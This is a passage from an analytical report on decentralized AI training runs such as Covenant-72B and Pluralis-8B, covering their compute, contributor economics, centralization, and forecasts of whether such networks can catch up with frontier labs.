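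| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Open to anyone; 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips |

Together, the four runs used about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the same formula, Meta used 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train Llama 2 70B alone in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 600 times the four runs combined.

The early models were also weak for the compute used to train them. Lidin and colleagues ran several models through the same seven multiple-choice tests. INTELLECT-1 scored lower than Meta's Llama 2 7B on all seven, though Llama 2 7B was trained with 40% more compute. Consilience was trained with several times as much compute as either model and scored lower than both on every test. On MMLU, which covers school and university subjects and has four options per question, it scored 24.2%, no better than guessing.

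Consilience was still in training, so its final version may have improved. Its training ran on Psyche, which Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes as a blockchain-coordinated network for training models on underused hardware.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B. It was also slightly ahead on one other test but behind on the remaining five, by up to about five points. Across all seven tests, Covenant-72B averaged 69.6% and Llama 2 70B averaged 71.3%.

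Lidin and colleagues point out that Meta's model was trained on nearly twice as much text. They attribute the differences mainly to data and training recipes, not to the internet connections. But the data may also have helped Covenant-72B, since most of its text came from DCLM, a filtered collection released a year after Llama 2. A clean test would be to train the same model on the same text, once in a data centre and once over the internet.

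K2, a 65-billion-parameter model that the LLM360 project trained on 1.4 trillion text tokens in a conventional data centre, averaged 69.3% on the same tests, almost the same as Covenant-72B. So training over the internet produced a model about as good as a data centre would have produced at that scale. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that people would have been pleased to use such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it looked a bit old-fashioned by 2026 (Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*).

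The run was permissionless, so anyone who met the technical requirements could join without an organiser's approval. It operated on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays reward tokens for AI work. Because strangers could send in useless or copied changes, a program called a validator measured whether submissions reduced the model's errors on small samples of text. It also checked whether a submission helped more with random text than with the text assigned to that participant. If it did, the participant had probably not done the assigned work, and the validator gave them a negative score.

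An average of 24.4 participants submitted changes in each round, and the validator accepted changes from 16.9 of them, with a limit of 20. A few spare participants were always available to replace anyone who left. The participants supplied the processors, but their changes travelled through storage run by Cloudflare, so the network relied on a large company to move its data.

Those participants needed expensive equipment. Cruz estimates that eight B200 chips rent for about $50 an hour, or $1,200 a day. He says the run was permissionless only in its rules, because almost nobody could join in practice. The chips alone can draw about eight kilowatts, more than most homes could spare around the clock, so most participants probably rented or ran machines in data centres.

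During the run, Epoch AI estimated the network's effective speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times less than a leading data centre's. Figures in the later paper imply a much lower speed. Each participant processed about 11.8 million text tokens per round, and a round took about 21 minutes including the exchange. With 16.9 participants, that is about 157,000 text tokens per second, or about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. By that measure, the data centre was more than 4,000 times faster. Epoch AI's figure may be closer to the chips' theoretical maximum.

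### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B used much less compute than Covenant-72B but came closer to the idea of pooling ordinary people's computers. Over 40 days, 330 contributors supplied machines, most of which had consumer graphics chips and ordinary internet connections. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The network processed about 170,000 text tokens per second and got 63% as much training from each unit of computing power as a data centre with H100 chips. The model's errors stayed close to those of a reference run in a data centre.

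The network was small. Avraham and colleagues report 4.2 text tokens for every trillion FLOP that the pooled chips could theoretically perform, so 170,000 text tokens per second implies about 40 petaFLOP/s, equivalent to roughly 40 H100s. INTELLECT-1 used as many as 112, and the largest data centres have about 300,000. Pluralis has shown that home machines can train a model together with a tolerable loss of efficiency, but not yet that enough of them will join to train a large model.

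It also kept some central control. A single Pluralis program decided which machines could join, checked that they were running the right software and assigned them to the stages that needed help. Other Pluralis services monitored the run and saved copies of its progress.

### Orion-100B, Teutonic and CrowdGPT

Larger parameter counts have attracted publicity, but they can mislead because they do not measure how much training a model has had. Orion-100B had 100 billion parameters, more than Covenant-72B. Macrocosmos trained it for about two days in mid-2026 on 48 A100 chips in five US data centres, then stopped because of the cost. By then it had been trained on 1.1 billion text tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total, using about 7 × 10^20 FLOP.

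Cruz describes it as a test of the system rather than a finished model. As a test it went well, with the chips working about 65% as fast as they would have side by side in a data centre. At 9,000 text tokens per second, though, the network would need almost four years of uninterrupted training to process as much text as Covenant-72B did.

Cruz also makes an economic argument. Sixteen A100s, enough to hold one copy of the model, can cost as little as $20 an hour, while a Covenant participant's eight B200s cost $50. But the B200s are about four times as fast in total, so each FLOP costs more on the A100s. The stronger argument for splitting the layers is that an individual can contribute a single A100 for $1.25 an hour.

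Macrocosmos rented the machines for Orion-100B itself rather than opening the run to the public. It had tried an open run in June 2025, aimed at a 15-billion-parameter model, but the system collapsed almost at once under overload and deliberate attacks. The company then spent most of a year experimenting with a model a tenth of that size. Its public project, Train at Home, lets strangers contribute their own computers, but only to models smaller than Orion-100B.

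The most ambitious plan came from Teutonic, the group that took over Covenant-72B's part of Bittensor from Covenant AI. Covenant AI had left in April 2026, accusing a Bittensor co-founder of holding too much control. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* reported that a model about 14 times the size of Covenant-72B would begin training in mid-to-late May. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* also described the run as upcoming.

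Teutonic instead opened a contest on 2 June for a smaller model. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the result has 8.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the planned trillion. Each contestant downloaded the current best model, tried to improve it and submitted the new version. A program then tested both on the same passages, and the new version replaced the current best only if its errors were lower by more than chance could explain.

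Challengers won 203 of 2,163 duels over 70 days. The best version averaged 62.3% on 11 tests, while Covenant-72B, which has eight times as many parameters, averaged 57.6%. Dendrite Holdings does not identify the training data or rule out overlap with the test questions, so part of the lead may come from such overlap.

The contest avoids the communication problem because contestants train separately, so each improvement has to come from a single contestant's machines. More than 90% of the challengers lost, and their work did not go into the model. The method can find a good recipe for a small model, but it does not pool many owners' processors to train a large one.

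Teutonic's next model is also well short of a trillion parameters. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes it as having about 110 billion, of which around 7.3 billion are active for any one text token. The published version was untrained, with its parameters set to random numbers.

CrowdGPT, a newer volunteer project, was at a similar starting point in December 2026. Participants are meant to train its model, *Crowd-v1*, together on their own computers, starting from parameters that were also set at random. The model has about 658 million parameters, close to the 600 million that a home connection can synchronise in ten minutes without compression. Even a successful run would produce a model with less than a hundredth of Covenant-72B's parameters.

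### Multi-site training by large companies

Large AI companies also split training across separate buildings or data centres, but over far better connections. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings. Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could train a 72-trillion-parameter model across 23 hypothetical data centres in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. Together the data centres would draw 10 gigawatts and could complete a run with 100 times Grok 4's compute in about 100 days.

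The sites would use ordinary data parallelism and exchange data after every batch. Each batch would take about 4.8 seconds, so Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second for the exchange, to lengthen the run by no more than 5%. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel through the 4,800 kilometres of fibre that would link the sites, which leaves most of that quarter of a second for sending the data. Sending it in time would require 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, 100 million times the speed of the home connection in the 5,000-year example.

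Epoch AI estimated that the connections would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion it would cost to build the data centres, and the servers would cost another $150 billion. The main benefit of using several sites is access to electricity, since few places can supply 10 gigawatts to a single site.

Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer single large sites while they can get enough power, because long-distance links require more engineering work and permits and add points of failure. Microsoft is already planning a network to train models across its data centres in different regions.

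A company with dedicated fibre has little need for SparseLoCo's extreme compression but may still want methods that work despite slow links and interruptions. Google DeepMind and Meta have both done substantial research on low-communication training, which could also help them reuse older chips and keep a run going when equipment fails. DiLoCo, the basis of both INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, came out of that research.

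## Do the reasons earlier networks fell short also apply to distributed training?

Methods such as DiLoCo have made slow internet connections a smaller obstacle to training than they seemed a few years ago. But earlier networks also fell short for other reasons. Contributors needed pay or a cause they believed in, incumbents kept growing, customers preferred a supplier they could hold responsible, and control tended to return to a few operators.

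Money and the incumbents' growth are the most serious obstacles for distributed training. Control has also begun to return to a few operators, though this threatens the networks' independence more than the quality of their models. Nobody has yet tested whether customers would rely on a model that a network runs.

### Tightly linked work on scattered machines

A machine sits idle while it waits for another machine's data. For this reason, volunteer computing kept to problems that split into independent pieces, and each relay slowed a Wi-Fi mesh. In 2004, Benkler described how scientists could get around this by redesigning a calculation to use a large, changing set of processors that exchange little data, even if this required more arithmetic in total.

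DiLoCo and its successors avoid most of the network traffic but lose some model quality, which takes extra compute to recover. The remaining waste is moderate. According to Avraham and colleagues, the chips that trained Pluralis-8B did useful arithmetic at 24% of their theoretical speed. Data centres also run well below theoretical speed, and Gensyn puts the same measure at 38% to 43% for Meta's largest Llama 3 model and 32% to 36% for OpenAI's GPT-4.

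Part of the data centres' waste comes from breakdowns. Meta's run was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and a single failed chip can stop thousands of others. Internet-wide training has to tolerate failures from the start, so its software might have an advantage as clusters grow. Gensyn itself, however, lists breakdowns among the obstacles because home machines fail more often.

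The new methods have been less successful than earlier networks at using large numbers of machines. Covenant-72B combined the work of at most 20 participants per round. Pluralis-8B admitted about 60 outside machines at a time, and applicants at 404 of 612 internet addresses never got in. SETI@home could always give a newcomer data from another part of the sky, but in training, each extra copy of the same layers adds to the drift between copies. The last stage of Pluralis-8B was the slowest, but the team decided against adding machines there because it judged that the extra drift would outweigh the gain in speed.

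Avraham and colleagues found that connection delays limited Pluralis-8B's speed more than bandwidth did. Larger models should ease some of this, because a 50-millisecond delay matters less when each machine has more arithmetic to do between messages. However, home graphics chips have little memory, so a much larger model would need more stages, and each additional stage adds another round trip over the internet.

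Slow connections are therefore a weaker obstacle than they were for earlier networks. They hardly matter for the part of reinforcement learning in which machines generate attempts separately. They also no longer prevent training a model from scratch in a run of Covenant-72B's size, but nobody has combined thousands of participants in one run.

### Paying the contributors

Volunteers drifted away from SETI@home, and networks that rely on goodwill stay small. Filecoin and Helium used tokens to attract far more equipment than their customers needed, so a network that pays with tokens can grow for years without finding customers.

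Benkler expected goodwill to work better than payment for small contributions, partly because pricing each one is costly. Early distributed-computing projects did run mostly on goodwill. In a poll of SETI@home's users, 58% said they took part mainly for the good of humanity, and 17% to keep their computers productive. Of the nearly 60 distributed-computing projects Benkler counted in November 2003, only two paid people according to their contributions.

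Distributed training differs from those projects in two ways. In Covenant-72B, a validator automatically measured how much each participant's work improved the model, which made contributions much easier to price. But the equipment doesn't fit Benkler's theory, which was about goods that ordinary people own and leave idle. Eight B200 chips rent for about $1,200 a day, and anyone who owns them can find a paying customer, so a network has to match the market price.

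Contributors to Pluralis-8B used cheaper equipment, and 55% of the machines had Nvidia RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards. But Pluralis required at least 80 gigabytes of main memory, more than most gaming PCs have, and the median machine had 504 gigabytes. Many of the machines were probably servers that were rented or already in use for other work.

At about 157,000 text tokens per second, training Covenant-72B on 1.1 trillion text tokens took about 81 days. An average of 24.4 participants submitted work, and at $1,200 a day each, their computing was worth an estimated $2.4 million. At the same price per FLOP, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $2.5 billion.

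Bittensor rewarded Covenant-72B's participants with tokens, and anyone may use the finished model for free, so the network does not depend on paying customers. Filecoin's early rewards did not depend on them either. The supply of computing was also not entirely dependable. Partway through the run, Lidin and colleagues had to extend the training schedule by the equivalent of about a week because they had fewer participants than planned.

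Alexander Long, who founded Pluralis, makes the best case that payment could still work. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), he accepted that volunteer computing had never come close to the big companies. He calculated that Folding@home's peak was about a hundredth of the computing power that Meta planned to buy in 2024 alone. But Bitcoin's miners, who are paid, used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times what Meta's new chips would use. Long concluded that one network could assemble far more equipment than any single company.

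Bitcoin shows that money can attract equipment on that scale, but also how much money it takes. Miners collect 3.125 new bitcoins per block, or about $13 billion a year at a price of $80,000 per bitcoin. Bitcoin can pay this because many people want to hold the coin, whether or not anyone uses the network for payments. A training network has to persuade people to hold its token for similar reasons, or sell something people will pay for.

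### Weights that nobody can copy

Pluralis plans to sell access to its models, which works only if participants cannot copy them. Splitting the layers among machines makes copying harder, but a participant could still collect every piece over time by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names.

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose changing the pieces all the time so that pieces from different moments don't fit together. Take a simplified model in which one machine multiplies by 6 and the next by 5, so that together they multiply by 30:

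1. The machines agree on a random number, say 2. One multiplies its weight by 2 and the other divides its weight by 2, which gives 12 and 2.5. The product is still 30.
2. Later they do the same with 4, which gives 48 and 0.625. The product is again 30.
3. A thief who copied 12 at the earlier time and 0.625 at the later time gets 7.5, which is useless.

The real method uses large random matrices, which the machines delete after each change. Long and colleagues tested it on existing models with about half a billion and one billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, the models' predictions were practically the same as before. Changing the weights every 30 seconds made the models about 3% slower to answer and used about 10% more memory. The team also attacked the method by retraining mismatched pieces until they worked together, which took at least 60% as much text as training a new model from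 scratch.

If this works at larger scale, contributors' money would come from people who want the product, which would answer the strongest objection to token rewards. No earlier network in this comparison could similarly turn pooled equipment into an asset that keeps earning money.

But the protection depends on no group of contributors controlling more than a small share of the machines, which would not be a safe assumption in a network as concentrated as Bitcoin's mining pools. It also cannot stop a customer from using a model's answers to train a rival model.

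A more basic problem is that a model with unextractable weights can't be freely copied, and free copying helped Linux and Wikipedia. The model exists only in pieces on contributors' machines, so it needs those machines every time someone uses it. If too many owners leave, customers lose the model, just as Filecoin's customers would lose their files if too many storage providers left. The network would also have to compete with open-weights models that are free to download.

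Paying contributors therefore remains difficult. Tokens can attract enough participants for a run costing a few million dollars, but it is unknown whether a network's model can earn enough to fund a much larger run.

### The incumbents keep growing

Supercomputers overtook SETI@home within about a year of the forecast that its lead would grow, and Amazon's S3 grew far faster than Filecoin. This happens because an incumbent reinvests its income in new equipment and can buy the improved technology that a network's supporters are counting on.

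AI companies have grown faster than any of those incumbents. According to Gensyn, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 20,000 chips with a combined peak of 6.28 exaFLOP/s. Meta's largest Llama 3 run used 16,000 newer chips with a combined peak of 15.8 exaFLOP/s. By the end of 2025, the largest data centres had the equivalent of about 300,000 of those newer chips, or roughly 300 exaFLOP/s, nearly 50 times the peak of the cluster that trained GPT-4.

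Gensyn argues that this will be hard to sustain. If the trend in training compute continued, the largest run in 2030 would need about 2 × 10^29 FLOP and 20 million H100 equivalents, more than the 15.7 million that Epoch AI estimated for the whole world in 2025. Factories might not make enough chips, power companies might not connect new data centres in time, and investors might lose patience. A network that could use small amounts of equipment and electricity wherever they were available would then have a chance to compete.

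Electricity is the most plausible of these limits. Long suggests that contributors could use cheap power sources too small for a data centre, such as landfill gas, and avoid the cost of cooling, which he puts at about 40% of a data centre's operating expenses. The saving on cooling is probably smaller than he implies, since chips give off just as much heat in a home, and home air conditioning also costs money. Large companies can also get around a power shortage by spreading a training run over several sites, and the fibre connecting them adds little to the cost.

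A chip shortage would hurt the networks too, because they would have to pay owners more to rent their chips. Gensyn expects the price per FLOP to fall by 80% to 90% by the end of the decade as new chips arrive. But large companies buy those chips first and in bulk, while the owner of a gaming PC might keep the same card for five years.

Long also argues that the cost of training hardly matters, because the best model wins nearly all the customers and can spread its cost over their use of it. He thinks a network would train that model, since it could in theory assemble more computing power than any company. But second-best models would then earn very little, and a network would have to survive on such models for years while it grew. Long answers that it could start with useful specialised models, such as one that imitates a particular voice. Those models need little compute, however, so almost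 any small company could also make them.

Long thanked Brukhman for comments on a draft of the essay. The two forecasts therefore should not count as independent opinions.

The investor Chris Dixon argued more generally in a16z crypto's *Why decentralization matters* (2018) that people underestimate the growth of decentralized networks because they compare them with incumbents at a single moment. In his view, an incumbent's product improves only as fast as its employees can improve it, while a network can attract developers from everywhere. His example was Wikipedia, which started out worse than Encarta but overtook it within a few years. He expected tokens to speed up this process by giving every participant a stake in the network's growth.

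Dixon's argument fits the methods of distributed training better than its computing power. Researchers at many organisations have publicly improved on DiLoCo, and anyone, including Google, can use their results. More developers can make each chip more productive, but they cannot supply the chips. Wikipedia needed very little equipment to overtake Encarta. To overtake a frontier lab, a network needs hundreds of times more equipment than any network has assembled so far, and the lab's own equipment is growing.

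Of the reasons earlier networks fell short, the incumbents' growth applies most strongly to distributed training. It would matter less only if the labs hit a limit that did not affect the networks, or if they chose to slow down.

### Who answers to the customer?

Storage customers could choose Backblaze over Filecoin and have a company to call for help. Telephone carriers used Helium's hotspots but kept dealing with subscribers themselves. Customers who depend on a service want to know who will fix it, and thousands of anonymous owners can't promise that anyone will.

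Training avoids some of this problem because it produces a file. Once a network has published a model's weights, any company can run the model on its own servers, promise to keep it working and take responsibility for it, so the customer never has to deal with the people who trained it. Covenant-72B's licence allows companies to do this. Red Hat built a large business in a similar way, by selling support for Linux, which was free.

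The advantage disappears if the weights are unextractable, since customers would then rely on the network every time they used the model. Their questions would pass through strangers' computers, any of which could fail. Long and colleagues measured the delay their method adds but did not test whether businesses would accept such a service.

Other customers might accept these drawbacks. Governments can order companies to cut off foreign users, as Vorick argued about cloud storage, and a company can withdraw a model or change what it refuses to do. According to Long, guaranteed access to a basic model is one of the main benefits of distributed training, and he also wants models free of what he calls political censorship. Someone who fears losing access to a frontier lab's products may prefer a worse model that nobody can switch off.

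This is a real reason for demand, but distributed training is not the only way to meet it. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published the weights of models they trained in their own data centres, and a user who has downloaded one can keep running it whatever happens to the company. The case for distributed training would be stronger if companies stopped publishing such models, or published only weak ones. Governments can also act against the networks' organisers, which are companies too.

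Accountability is therefore a small obstacle for models with open weights. Its effect on models that stay inside a network is untested, because no such network has sold a model to many customers.

### Control returns to a few operators

Two mining pools produce almost half of Bitcoin's blocks, and most of the servers that index IPFS run in commercial clouds. The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike, a co-founder of the messaging service Signal, argued in *My first impressions of web3* (2022) that "people don't want to run their own servers, and never will," so companies offer to run them. These companies can also change their products quickly, whereas a shared protocol changes only when everyone agrees. Email was still not encrypted by default after more than 30 years, while WhatsApp encrypted all its messages within a year.

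Marlinspike tested this on applications built on the Ethereum blockchain. Almost all of them reached the blockchain through one of two companies, Infura or Alchemy, and trusted whatever those companies sent back. He also created a digital collectible whose image changed depending on where someone viewed it. When the marketplace OpenSea removed it, it also vanished from his wallet, because the wallet got its list of collectibles from OpenSea, even though the blockchain still recorded him as the owner.

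The blog post *Unpacking Moxie's "People don’t want to run their own servers, and never will"* agrees that it is hard to get non-technical people to run a server at home but calls "never" too strong. The queue for Pluralis-8B supports the objection a little, since people at several hundred addresses did want to run a machine for it. Admitted applicants waited a median of 5.8 hours, and about half of them came back and joined again later. But they were enthusiasts, and they joined a system that Pluralis ran. The two largest open runs both depended on central services:

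| Job | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting participants | Open to anyone with the required chips | A Pluralis program checks each machine and assigns its place |
| Combining the work | A validator program chooses up to 20 participants per round | Only Pluralis machines calculate the averages |
| Holding the model | Every participant has a full copy | Pluralis alone runs the first and last stages |
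| Storing shared data | Cloudflare | A commercial cloud service, for saved copies of the model |

Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", although they hope eventually to do without central coordination. The two stages that Pluralis ran alone had 30% of the pooled computing power. Pluralis also kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those were as fast as its other machines, the company supplied about 56% of the total.

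Pluralis had technical reasons for keeping the averaging to itself. Each averaging machine handles one slice of the parameters, and if it leaves halfway through, nobody gets the average for that slice. The job therefore went to machines with fast, reliable connections. Skype had given users with good connections a similar role and later replaced them with its own servers. Slow and unreliable connections are thus partly why central control returns.

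Pluralis had machines in every stage and saved copies of each, so it could assemble the full model, which the contributors could not do. It can also exclude any contributor by not renewing their permission to take part, which expires after a while.

Covenant-72B's dependence on Cloudflare looks easier to end. Participants exchanged changes through Cloudflare's storage, which spared them from connecting directly to one another and let the validator check the changes without putting them on the blockchain. Other companies sell similar storage, so a future run could switch. It was harder to settle who controlled Bittensor itself.

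Bittensor consists of many separate projects, called subnets, which compete for newly created tokens. Covenant AI ran three of them, including the one that trained Covenant-72B. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced on 9 April 2026, about a month after that training run finished, that the company was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare wrote that Bittensor's promise that no single entity controls it was "a lie". Officially, three people shared control over network upgrades, but Dare said Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the group.

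Dare accused Steeves of cutting off the subnets' token rewards, removing the team's power to moderate its own discussion channels, shutting down its subnet infrastructure without consulting anyone, and selling large amounts of tokens during disputes to pressure the company. Bittensor's main token, TAO, fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement.

Steeves replied the next day, as quoted in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had no power to stop the rewards and did not know what the accusation about infrastructure meant. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's subnets because the subnets were not running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily removed Dare's power to delete posts, which Steeves described as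 honest criticism, but said he had restored it. He did not answer the claim that he controlled the three-person group.

Dare and Steeves both co-wrote the 2025 paper that introduced the validator, and outsiders cannot settle all of their dispute. But Steeves's own account supports part of Dare's complaint. He said that his sales affected the subnets' rewards in the same way as any other holder's. If so, a large investor without any special authority can reduce a project's income by selling its tokens, which could disrupt a training run that lasts for months.

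Dixon had expected tokens to prevent this kind of conflict. Participants would have a "voice" in running the network, and if that failed they could "exit" by selling their tokens or copying the code to start a rival network. By Dare's account, Covenant AI had little voice, but it was able to exit. The company left with its expertise, and the Teutonic group took over the subnet. Other token holders, who had no part in the dispute, bore part of the cost.

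Central control can help performance. When Covenant-72B's progress began to level off, Lidin and colleagues made the shared model change in smaller steps, and its results improved. A network that had to vote first would have been slower, as Marlinspike would predict. A network directed by one company might therefore train better models, but its contributors would have less say over them.

Marlinspike proposed accepting that a few companies will run the servers and using cryptography so that users don't have to trust them. Pluralis does this in a small way. Its central program signs each contributor's credentials, and the machines can then check one another's identities without contacting it. No one has a way to prove, with as little computation, that a stranger did a training calculation correctly. Covenant-72B's validator could only estimate from samples whether contributors' work was correct.

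Open weights give contributors the strongest protection against an operator they dislike. Covenant AI's departure did not take Covenant-72B away from anyone, because everyone could already download it. Unextractable weights might let a network pay its contributors, but would make it harder for them to leave, because they could not take the model with them.

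## How likely is distributed training to match the frontier labs?

Forecasters disagree about whether distributed networks can gather enough computing power to train a competitive model. If they cannot, token rewards, unextractable weights and central coordinators will matter little.

Brukhman is the most confident, though he doesn't say when decentralized networks would catch up. His July 2026 article for Fair Observer describes them as a third competitor in the AI race, closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. He says about 80% of US AI start-ups build on China's open-source AI, and that decentralized networks could solve an economic problem it faces.

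Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that decentralized networks were unlikely to gather as much compute as frontier training uses this decade, though it did not expect them to trail very far behind. Clark reviewed that analysis in *Import AI 439* and agreed that networks would probably never match the frontier, but he thought they could come much closer. He wrote that about five companies now decide what happens at the frontier, so even narrowing the gap would change who has a say. After Covenant-72B appeared, Clark imagined people running many network-trained models on their own devices, with the large companies' models running in the cloud.

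Brukhman invests in the networks, and Clark co-founded one of the companies the networks are meant to rival. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, has no comparable stake.

### Clark's dated forecasts

Clark has also made two forecasts specific enough to score. In *Import AI 409*, published in April 2025, he recalled predicting a distributed run of 30 billion parameters by that month. He counted the forecast as correct because Prime Intellect had just started INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion parameters. He then predicted a run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025.

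INTELLECT-2 began with a model that Alibaba had trained, and Prime Intellect added only reinforcement learning. The first run of that size to start from scratch was Nous Research's Consilience, which began in May 2025, a few weeks after Clark's deadline. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* gives 12 September as the launch date of Covenant-72B, which finished the following March.

| Forecast | Run started in time? | Run finished in time? |
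|---|---|---|
| 30 billion by April 2025, counting post-training | Yes, INTELLECT-2 | No, it finished in May |
| 30 billion by April 2025, from scratch only | No, Consilience started in May | No |
| 70 to 100 billion by December 2025 | Yes, Covenant-72B | No, it finished in March 2026 |

Clark counted his first forecast as correct when the training run had only started. By the same standard, his second forecast also came true, and more convincingly, since Covenant-72B was trained from scratch. On the strictest reading, he missed both, the second by about three months. That is still a good record for a field in which most forecasts have no date.

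Parameter counts are a weak test, though. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls Orion-100B the largest decentralized run announced, but Orion-100B used about one seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute. Clark could be right about every parameter count even if the gap with the frontier labs grew.

Network operators have set harder targets and missed them by more. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that Prime Intellect aimed to train models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. It also reports that INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, although the cause was unclear.

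Teutonic planned a trillion-parameter run for May 2026 but instead produced Teutonic-I 10B, a model about a hundredth that size. BlockEden.xyz noted at the time that the planned date fell while US regulators were considering a fund that would hold Bittensor's token. A success would have been especially valuable then, which is a reason to discount the forecast.

### How long catching up would take

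Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs. The networks' compute had been growing 20-fold a year and the frontier labs' 5-fold. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years, around the end of 2030.

Epoch AI gives five and a half years for distributed training to catch up, which would fit a starting gap of about 2,000-fold that shrinks fourfold a year (4^5.5 = 2,048). Its figures are consistent with a gap of that size. The distributed runs Epoch AI lists used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, roughly 800 to 8,000 times as much.

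The growth rates are also uncertain. Epoch AI derives the 20-fold figure from a 600,000-fold rise since 2020. At 20-fold a year, that rise would take 4.4 years. If it took five, the rate was about 14-fold a year.

The frontier labs may slow down too. Epoch AI found that their training runs have grown 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for about a third of their scaling progress. It expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, after which extending them further would not be worthwhile. If runs stop getting longer, 5-fold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless the labs make up for it with more chips.

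| Assumption changed | Years to catch up |
|---|---|
| None (gap of 1,000, growth of 20-fold and 5-fold) | 5.0 |
| The gap is 8,000 | 6.5 |
| Networks grow 14-fold a year | 6.6 |
| Frontier labs grow 3.6-fold a year | 4.0 |

All of these projections extend a short trend far into the future. In 2016, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested this kind of forecast on 53 technologies, using each one's early costs to predict its later costs. In their basic model, the typical error grows with the square root of *τ + τ²/m*, where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of years of past data. With five years of data, a five-year forecast is therefore about three times as uncertain as a one-year forecast (√10 versus √1.2). The technologies they studied were also established products with fairly steady trends, whereas the networks' trend is based on a few experimental projects.

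### How much equipment a network could gather

Five years of 20-fold growth would multiply the networks' compute by 3.2 million. Starting from 6 × 10^23 FLOP, they would need a run of about 2 × 10^30. Epoch AI used two earlier networks to judge how much equipment they could really assemble:

- Folding@home reported a peak of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, one twenty-fifth of Grok 4's total.
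- Bitcoin's miners have about $30 billion of hardware and infrastructure. The same money would buy an AI data centre of roughly one gigawatt, which could complete a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI concluded that the largest distributed training runs could grow 50-fold to 5,000-fold. At 20-fold a year, a 5,000-fold rise would take log 5,000 / log 20 = 2.84 years. In that time the frontier labs' compute, growing 5-fold a year, would rise 5^2.84, or about 97-fold. The labs, now 1,000 times ahead, would still be 1,000 × 97 / 5,000 = 19 times ahead.

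| Limit | Growth available | Years until used up | Frontier labs' remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home's peak | 50-fold | 1.3 | about 160 times |
| Bitcoin's hardware | 5,000-fold | 2.8 | about 20 times |

Epoch AI says instead that the fast growth could last three to six years. That is hard to reconcile with 20-fold annual growth, which would reach even the higher limit, a 5,000-fold rise, in less than three years. The networks don't catch up over these longer periods either. A 5,000-fold rise over three years is 17-fold a year and leaves the labs 25 times ahead. Over six years, it is only about 4-fold a year, which is slower than the labs' own growth, and the labs' lead would widen to about 3,000 times.

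However, $30 billion will buy more computing power every year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. If the limit rises at that rate, the networks can grow fast for 3.3 years, at which point the labs are about 11 times ahead. After that, the networks could grow only as fast as chips improved, and the gap would widen again.

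The Folding@home limit is less certain and could be too high or too low. By the stricter count of Zimmerman and colleagues, the network peaked at about 1.01 exaFLOP/s, which lowers the limit to about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. But home graphics chips have improved since 2020. According to Kryś and colleagues, about 280,000 graphics chips supplied 94% of the network's speed. The same number of Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming cards, at about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s each and the 24% efficiency of Pluralis-8B, could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a tenth of Grok 4's compute. That would require combining hundreds of thousands of machines, whereas Pluralis-8B had about 60 outside machines at a time.

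Idle AI chips are the largest potential source of computing power for distributed training. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide, but most belong to companies that already use them or rent them out. It estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold about 71% of the world's AI computing power, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had access to 20% to 30% of it at the end of 2025, partly by renting from those five companies.

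That leaves about 4.6 million H100 equivalents with other owners. If a tenth of them joined a network for 100 days and ran at 30% of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice Grok 4's total. Enough equipment therefore exists, but volunteer computing received only about one two-thousandth of what Anderson's participation rates implied. A similar shortfall here would reduce the 460,000 H100 equivalents to 230. Covenant-72B used about 160 chips at a time, though they were of a newer type.

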